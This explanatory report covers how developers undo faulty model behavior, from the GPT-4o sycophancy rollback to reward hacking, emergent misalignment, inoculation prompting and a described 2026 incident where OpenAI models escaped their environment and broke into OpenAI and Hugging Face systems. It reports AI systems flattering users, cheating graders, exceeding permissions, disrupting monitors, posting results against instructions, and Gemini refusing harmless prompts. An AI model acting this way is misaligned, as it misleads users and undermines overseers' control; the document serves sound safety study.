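Mixing gained much less in a later forecasting competition, whose test period ran from January 18 to February 16, 2021. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) reports an average error of 10.9 megawatts for a mixture of 28 models and 11.2 for the best single model, which nobody could have identified in advance. A mixture of only the seven linear models did slightly worse than the best of them. Another entry, *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand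 Forecasting* (2021), notes that it was unclear which lockdown habits, such as working from home and getting up later, would persist for months or years. A mixture can adapt whether such habits fade or persist, as long as at least one of its models still learns from new data.

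## Rolling back a faulty update to a language model

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily (sycophancy). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring an earlier version also removed the update's improvements and could not undo all the effects the faulty version had already had.

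### Training and instructions

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a language model. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and apply supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals to score the model's answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

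A company can also change a model's behavior with a system prompt, a written instruction that the software places at the start of a conversation. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the company can reverse it by editing the text. But the instruction only affects conversations that include it, and the model may not follow it if training gave the model a strong tendency to do something else.

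### How the update passed its tests

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a share w of the total weight, the rewards are

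honest reply: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering reply: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w.

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once w, the weight on user approval, exceeds one-third. If three changes each move 12 percent of the weight to user approval, the honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of them, but the flattering reply scores higher after all three, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

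OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a few with high scores for intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving small groups of users different versions to try. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. This was weak evidence that HH was better, because its training had rewarded pleasing users and the A/B test measured whether it pleased them.

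None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models had a section against it, a former employee told Fortune (2025). Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said that it felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these staff found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers found the behavior slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. In both accounts, the company gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

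### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that the chatbot's praise was absurd. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

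The original system prompt may have caused part of the problem. The programmer Willison (2025) compared leaked prompts and found that the original included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. An OpenAI employee wrote that this prompt had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found a fix. OpenAI later attributed the fault mainly to training and said the new prompt had mitigated much of the harm. It has not published measurements that separate the effects of the prompt from those of training.

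The rollback also removed the update's improvements. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better decisions about when to save memories. One set of parameters contained both the improvements and the fault, so OpenAI could not restore the old version and keep the improvements. To keep them, it would have had to repeat the training without the faulty part and test the result, whereas the operator of an anomaly detector can restore a snapshot and replay the clean records.

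The restored version was not free of the fault either. It was an update from late March called GG, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When each update bundles many changes, going back further can remove more of a fault that built up gradually, but it also discards more useful learning.

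### Choosing a response

| Response | Speed | Reach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction change | Hours | Conversations that include the instruction | Side effects on other tasks, and the tendency stays in the parameters |
| Full rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed in the model | Loss of improvements, and the old version may have the same fault |
| Partial undo | Quick to compute, slower to test | Everything the update changed, but only in part | The result may be worse than either version |
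| Corrective retrain | Weeks or months | The chosen behavior and anything else the training changes | New faults, such as refusing harmless requests |

Changing a model's instructions is the fastest option, but even a short instruction can do unexpected harm. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic instructed the models in its coding assistant, Claude Code, to write less. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality on two models, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. A company rushing to undo a faulty update has much less time to test a new instruction.

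Rollback is most attractive soon after a release, when the old version is still recent and the cause of the fault is unknown. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

Retraining can target the fault and keep the improvements, but it requires some idea of the cause and takes much longer. GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, was released in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. The responses also work well in sequence, with an instruction to limit the harm for a day, a rollback to replace the faulty version, and then retraining under less time pressure.

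### Moving the parameters part of the way back

A company that has both checkpoints can create a model between them without any training. For every parameter, it calculates

partly restored value = old + k(new − old).

The factor k sets the fraction of the update to keep, from 0 for a complete rollback to 1 for the full update. If an update changed a parameter from 0.20 to 0.60, a k of 0.25 gives 0.30.

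In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested the same formula as a way to limit each new round of training. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on 200 books, one after another, and kept only part of the change after each book. Across their experiments, keeping part of the change often gave better average performance than keeping all of it, especially after long training on one kind of data. When they further pretrained existing models, it also worked better than training with proportionally smaller steps.

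Keeping only part of an update helps when the full update goes past the best point on the path from the old model to the new one. Suppose the average loss along this path is 1 + (k − 0.6)², where k is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The loss is 1.36 at k = 0, 1.16 at k = 1, and only 1 at k = 0.6, so undoing part of the update is better than keeping all of it or rolling it all back.

Averaging the old and new parameters may not produce behavior halfway between the two models. Suppose a model's probability of flattery is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s rises linearly from −3 at the old parameters to 5 at the new ones. The old model flatters in 5 percent of its replies and the new one in 99 percent. At the midpoint, s is 1 and the model still flatters in 73 percent. Reducing this to 27 percent requires moving only a quarter of the way from the old parameters to the new ones (k = 0.25),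 which would also lose three-quarters of any benefit that grew in proportion to k.

Averaging the old and new parameters can produce a bad model even when both versions are good. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two parameters in turn. The old values are 1 and 4 and the new ones are 4 and 1, so both versions multiply the input by 4. With the averaged parameters, both 2.5, the network multiplies it by 6.25. The same problem can occur in language models because they also pass their inputs through many layers of parameters.

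Baumann and colleagues found such failures in practice when they examined the path between general Qwen2.5 models and versions with extensive further training on code. Performance dropped severely between the two ends.

The danger seems much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found smooth paths between four base models and their fine-tuned versions. For coding and mathematics models with long further pretraining, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 units along the path, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of at least 800. The GPT-4o update was closer to ordinary fine-tuning. But a smooth path shows only that the models along it predict text well, and a model can do that and still flatter its users.

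The formula may be safest as a diagnostic. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) measures performance at several points along the path to see whether fine-tuning went further than its gains required. A company could measure sycophancy and mathematics the same way. If most of the gain in mathematics appears early on the path and most of the sycophancy appears late, a partial undo is worth considering. If they rise together, a partial undo can't separate them, because k shrinks every part of a bundled update equally.

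### Removed behavior can return

Unlearning is a more selective way to undo what a model learned. It trains the model to stop producing certain knowledge or behavior while trying to preserve everything else. Several experiments suggest that it often hides the knowledge or behavior without removing it.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compared methods for making language models unlearn harmful information. Most methods reduced accuracy on the removed material to below 40 percent, close to the 35 percent expected from guessing. Retraining the models on similar but different material raised that accuracy above 45 percent after one pass through the data and to around 50 percent after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40 percent.

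*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a comparable test on models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity material. After modest retraining, models treated with two of the unlearning methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behavior. Tests of whether removed knowledge returns therefore need to measure ordinary abilities too.

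Retraining can restore removed knowledge even when the new data doesn't contain it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that retraining on harmless data restored the target knowledge in most of the models it tested. Researchers disagree about which harmless data has the strongest effect. *BLUR* (2025) found a stronger effect when the new data overlapped more with the removed data, while *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to similarity in form. In its example, questions about other people in the same format brought the answers back, but questions about the same people in a different format did not.

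*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation: unlearning makes the model less likely to express the knowledge but leaves intact the structure that earlier training created. Most of these experiments concern facts, so they are only indirect evidence about a disposition such as flattery, but they are still a good reason to retest for the original fault after every later update. A full rollback is safer in this respect if the old checkpoint never had the behavior, though retraining it with the same faulty reward could recreate the problem.

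### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old parameters does not change what the faulty version already wrote. ChatGPT can save information about users and draw on it in later conversations. If the faulty model recorded on Saturday that a user was a brilliant entrepreneur, the restored model could still use that note on Wednesday. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Deleting all memories from the affected days would remove such notes, along with many accurate ones.

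Rolling back a faulty update does not change models already derived from it, such as a fine-tuned copy or a smaller model trained on its answers. Everyone used GPT-4o through OpenAI's systems, so the company could replace it for all of them. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights it released in August 2025 for others to run on their own computers. Marketing AI Institute quotes a warning, prompted by the GPT-4o case, that nobody can roll back an open model. A developer can publish a corrected version, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

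The faulty version's outputs may also enter later training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a reward for ChatGPT's playful "Nerdy" personality happened to favor metaphors about goblins and other creatures. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its replies as in all others.

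The habit also spread to replies without the personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which reward made the words more common, model-written answers containing them went into fine-tuning data, and that data made later models use them more. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction. Using the command brings the mentions back because the habit is in the model's parameters.

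### Traits that no filter can see

Mentions of goblins are easy to find with a word search, but some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. This is called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them also came to prefer owls.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that more serious behavior can spread in this way. They steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, then had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. Student models trained on these sequences tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this steering did so in at most 7.3 percent.

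The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. In another experiment by the same researchers, text was enough. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. In the best setup, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

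Training on more model-generated data can make a student model more likely to pick up its teacher's hidden traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on off-topic data from a teacher that had been instructed to be evil. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7 percent of test questions after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7 percent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 percent for a control model. A developer who tests only a small sample of generated data could therefore miss a trait that appears after full training.

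Researchers dispute how often this happens in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favorites with the matching prompt and 12.9 percent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

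Other results suggest the effect is less fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) transferred traits even when it trained all the parameters, using a teacher whose internal activity the researchers had altered directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, though not for every trait. In its text-summarizing task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

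Transfer also seems strongest between closely related models. The preference for owls passed only between models with the same base, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer across models, although Dong and colleagues still detected some across model families. This matters after a rollback because a company's next update may well start from the same base as the faulty one. Researchers induced the traits in these experiments on purpose, so the risk from an accidental fault is uncertain. Recording which version wrote each answer takes little effort and lets the company leave everything the faulty version wrote out of later training data, including answers that look harmless.

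### Reasons to hesitate

Users may have come to rely on the newer behavior. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Thousands of users reportedly objected (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

That was a replacement, not a rollback, but the complaints show that withdrawing a familiar model can upset the people who use it. Few people can have come to depend on the April update in four days, so this objection is mostly a reason to roll back quickly. If an update has been in use for several months, the company could give notice or let users keep the newer version for a while. This is a poor solution for sycophancy, though, because the people who most want to keep the flattering version may be the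 ones it harms.

A rollback can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's teams examined how they had made HH and concluded that they had caused the April fault by giving too much weight to conversations users liked. To trace the goblins, OpenAI compared stored training outputs with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality favored outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the data sets OpenAI checked. Neither investigation would have been possible if the company had deleted the faulty model's training records.

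Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in 2026 show how hard it can be to reconstruct a fault from complaints alone. Three changes affected different users at different times, and the company's tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Before a rollback, a company should therefore save the faulty checkpoint, its system prompt, the reward settings and, where privacy rules allow, a sample of conversations. It can study them offline while users are back on the old version.

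When several things change at once, it is harder to tell which one fixed the problem. OpenAI replaced the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old parameters on Monday, so a drop in complaints that week could have come from either change. Delaying the rollback to find out would have exposed users to the fault for longer. With a saved copy of HH, OpenAI could still have tested it with both prompts after the rollback.

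## Dealing with behavior learned in faulty training environments

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within days because it knew which update was at fault. A developer has less information when the fault lies in the training tasks and is discovered weeks or months later. For example, a coding task may have accepted programs that passed its test without solving the problem, or a grader (the program or model that assigns rewards) may have received information it should not have. The abnormal period is then the training itself, and the same tasks may have taught the model both useful skills and a habit of cheating.

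### How training rewards a shortcut

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as looking up the answer to a problem instead of solving it. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, so a shortcut can become common even if the model rarely tries it at first.

In a simplified version of training, a model starts out cheating in 1 percent of its attempts and always succeeds when it cheats. Each round multiplies the shares of honest and dishonest attempts by their success rates, then rescales them to total 100 percent. The table shows the share of dishonest attempts.

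| Success rate of honest attempts | Start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 20% | 86% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Cheating spreads fastest on hard tasks. On a broken task that has no honest solution, it is the only thing that earns a reward.

The habit may also extend beyond the task. A model that cheats on a coding test could have learned to use one trick on one kind of test, to satisfy graders by any means available, or to disregard what people want. All three produce the same answer on the training task and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the narrowest one.

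### From a narrow lesson to a broad disposition

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that these models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

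The experiment had two controls, one with secure code and one with the same insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned on ordinary questions. The same insecure code thus had different effects depending on the request, which suggests that the models had learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as how to write it.

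Other kinds of narrow training have had similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Even harmless examples can have this effect. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models trained on demonstrations of low-stakes cheating went on to cheat at chess, and some of their answers discussed subjugating humanity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies a lot from question to question. A short test can therefore easily miss it.

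All of these models learned by imitating written examples. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) came closer to real training. It repeated an Anthropic experiment with openly available models, using reinforcement learning on programming problems that the models could pass by cheating in three ways. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings.

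In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats. Two of the four models then learned to cheat. The table shows how often those two, each trained twice, misbehaved in later tests.

| Model | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
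| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

One test accounts for more than four-fifths of the first run's average. The larger model's average was clearly higher than that of a copy trained the same way with the cheats disabled. The evidence for the smaller model is weaker, because its comparison copy had also become slightly more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues concluded that cheating was easy to produce but broad misalignment followed inconsistently.

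In the largest experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch, which the checkpoint it started from never did. But it behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to pursue rewards by almost any means, which is broader than cheating on coding tasks but narrower than general malice. A developer who repairs most faulty tasks would presumably get a weaker effect.

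### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

If what a model learns from an answer depends on the request, a developer can change what it learns by changing the request. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behavior, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

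The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the answer is already likely. In the simplest case, the push on an answer's score is

push = 1 − current probability of the answer.

If a model would cheat 1 percent of the time, training on a cheating example pushes it toward cheating with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises that probability to 90 percent, the strength is only 0.10.

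The effect on later behavior is easiest to calculate in log odds. Suppose training continues until the model has a 99 percent chance of cheating on the training tasks.

1. Without the instruction, the log odds must rise from −4.6 to 4.6. If this changes the model's general tendency, the model will also cheat 99 percent of the time after release.
2. With the instruction, the log odds start at 2.2 and need to rise by only 2.4.
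3. When the developer removes the instruction, the log odds are −4.6 + 2.4 = −2.2, so the model cheats 10 percent of the time. If half of the rise applies only when the instruction is present, the figure is about 3 percent.
4. If someone restores the instruction, the model again cheats 99 percent of the time.

Several results from Tan and colleagues support this account. An instruction that described the unwanted behavior worked, but a similar one that didn't mention it had no effect. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A matching test with a character who used capitals gave a weaker result.

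The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three data sets. The models still showed the narrow behavior they had trained on, including writing insecure code, so an instruction aimed at malice can leave the original fault in place.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent the narrow fault. They trained a model only on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, probably because it still learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training were usually better at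 preventing the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

### Where inoculation falls short

The developer has to know about the fault before training, so inoculation cannot repair a model that has already been trained. A developer who finds the fault later can use inoculation only by returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the affected training with the instruction added. Its effectiveness can also depend on small details of wording. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made an instruction against sycophancy much less effective. The protection may also weaken with longer training, and two of their six models became more likely to follow instructions that asked for the bad behavior.

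Inoculation applied earlier in training may cope better with unforeseen faults. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on risky advice, from 49 to 21 percent on the subject of the fine-tuning and from 41 to 17 percent on other subjects. It helped even when the earlier material covered different kinds of misconduct from the fine-tuning data. Ordinary inoculation reduced misalignment more on the subject of the fine-tuning and about as much on other subjects.

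The behavior also returns with the instruction in practice, as in the last step of the calculation above. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, which led the models to identify themselves as Hitler in 31 percent of replies. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1 percent of replies, but with it the rate was close to 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behavior back. Far fewer prompts did so after a different inoculation, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

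Reinforcement learning may carry less of this risk because the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written under the inoculation instruction. When they restored that instruction, the model gave misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers helped only one of the two other models tested. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the inoculated model learns to answer the same way with and without the instruction.

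### OpenAI's quarantined research model

In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models left their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the main cause was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

An internal team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious those signs were. They repaired the affected service, which did not change the model, and resumed testing. The behavior returned within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue.

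OpenAI then looked for the origin of the behavior in the model's training, using improved monitors to review the reasoning and actions recorded in millions of attempts. Cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the rewards had reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the incident. Stronger evidence would require comparing the model with a copy trained without the cheating. Qi and colleagues' experiment comes close to this comparison, and they tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in such incidents.

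According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had shut down all work with the model's family and locked the weights by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which shows why a developer needs a complete list of copies. OpenAI moved the checkpoints from their original locations to restricted storage.

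The response also delayed other models. On August 18, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the new safeguards.

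Impossible tasks contributed heavily to this behavior. In the security test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that the models discussed with one another without permission, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task in a large training run can be solved legitimately.

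OpenAI is therefore expanding the use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for correctly reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If cheating goes undetected 40 percent of the time and then earns 1 point, it earns 0.4 points on average, so a reward of 0.5 for stopping would make stopping the better choice. But if the grader gave 0.5 for stopping on any task, the model would also learn to give up whenever its chance of success was below half, so the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones.

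### A grader that saw too much

Some training errors involve what the grader could see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, training can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less reliable as evidence.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such errors at Anthropic. The company disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8 percent of reasoning texts to the reward function while training Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well. A separate error during Opus 4.6's training affected far fewer attempts, mostly near the end.

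Redwood Research argues that the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. That seems right even if the reward function did no harm, because the developer can no longer rely on the reasoning to check. The small share of affected attempts offers only limited reassurance. In a different setting, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in models even when insecure code made up 5 percent of the training data.

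### Discard, go back, retrain or keep

| Choice | Effect on the fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the model | Removes it, provided that derived models go too | All of the training |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Removes whatever the model learned after that point | Repeating the later training with repaired tasks |
| Retrain over the fault | Reduces it, but may leave it in some contexts | Further training and much wider testing |
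| Keep the model after tests | Leaves it unchanged | Continued monitoring, and harm from anything the tests missed |

Quarantining a model postpones the choice between keeping and undoing what it learned, and preserves the evidence. OpenAI's report describes conditions for using restricted models again, so locking the weights did not necessarily mean discarding them.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is the most dependable way to save part of the training if the developer can tell when the fault began. The starting checkpoint in Qi and colleagues' experiment was clean, but cheating in OpenAI's run increased gradually, so there may have been no clear boundary between clean and affected checkpoints. A developer could run the improved monitor on records from the whole run and choose a checkpoint from before the increase.

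Further training to correct the fault takes less compute and can work well on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. They also tried mixing the two kinds of data from the start. In the first three rows of the next table, the cue is an instruction to put the answer in a code template. In the last row, it is a note that the material is for a class.

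| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

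Retraining afterward left far less misalignment than mixing the data did, though what remained was still about ten times more common with the cue than without it. This is fairly good evidence that retraining helps with a mild fault, but weaker evidence that it helps with a habit built up by long reinforcement learning, because these models learned their misalignment from a short round of fine-tuning. Unlearning and partial undoing have similar weaknesses.

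Keeping the model may be reasonable if the fault was small and the developer can limit how people use it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. However, these safeguards work only where the developer applies them, and the internal tests in July did not have them.

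OpenAI plans to set severity thresholds that determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during training or deals with it before the next run. Setting them in advance should make it harder to use the high cost of a run so far as a reason to excuse a serious fault.

### When a clean test result is misleading

The code template results in the table show one way a faulty model can pass tests. A developer who asked GPT-4o only ordinary questions would have seen almost no difference between versions trained on 20 percent and 90 percent insecure code. Tests therefore need to include the formats, tools and subjects of the faulty tasks.

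A reward-seeking model raises a different problem, because a test usually has a grader too. If the grader appears to reward good behavior, the model will behave well, which reveals little about what it would do if cheating were rewarded. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without any special prompting. Qi and colleagues' model was hard to identify as misaligned using normal behavioral tests. To detect reward-seeking, a developer has to give the model a way to cheat that appears to earn a reward.

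Audits before release have had mixed results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. But the three models had not learned to hide their sabotage. When Anthropic later examined its models' behavior in cybersecurity incidents, it found that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a broken security task that has no permitted solution.

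Rare behavior is also easy to miss by chance. In the experiment above, retraining left a misbehavior rate of 0.41 percent. A model with that rate has a 66 percent chance of completing a test of 100 answers without a failure, but would misbehave about 4,100 times in a million answers. Even after 1,000 answers without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

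Comparing the later model with an earlier checkpoint makes these tests more informative, even if the developer intends to keep the later model. The developer can give both models the same tasks, with and without an opportunity to cheat. If only the later model cheats, the difference is an effect of the training in between. If neither cheats, the result applies only to the kinds of cheating that the tests made possible.

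## Training a language model on its incidents without overcorrecting

After a harmful failure, the developer may train the model to avoid a repeat but make the correction too broad. A model that once gave dangerous advice about a medicine might stop answering any question about medicines. A correction is an *overcorrection* if it causes more error in normal conditions than it prevents. In language models, the usual sign is a rise in *false refusals*, or refusals of harmless requests. False refusals rarely make the news, so they can continue long after the emergency has ended.

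### Google's image generator in 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people in early February 2024. Google had tuned it to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people when a user asked for a group such as football players. Google turned the feature off about three weeks after the launch.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes two errors. The model was tuned to show a variety of people, but the tuning did not account for requests where variety was wrong, such as those for a specific type of person or a historical setting. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts.

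The second error was a false refusal, but in the first Gemini produced a wrong picture, which a count of refusals would have missed. Testing requests just outside the tuning's intended scope, such as historical scenes, would probably have revealed the first error before release. Raghavan gives no figures and does not explain why Gemini became more cautious.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more systematic response to a failure. The company had given some staff access to a model that works alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when something blocked their work, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's chat system, but it followed a benchmark's instructions and published them on a public website.

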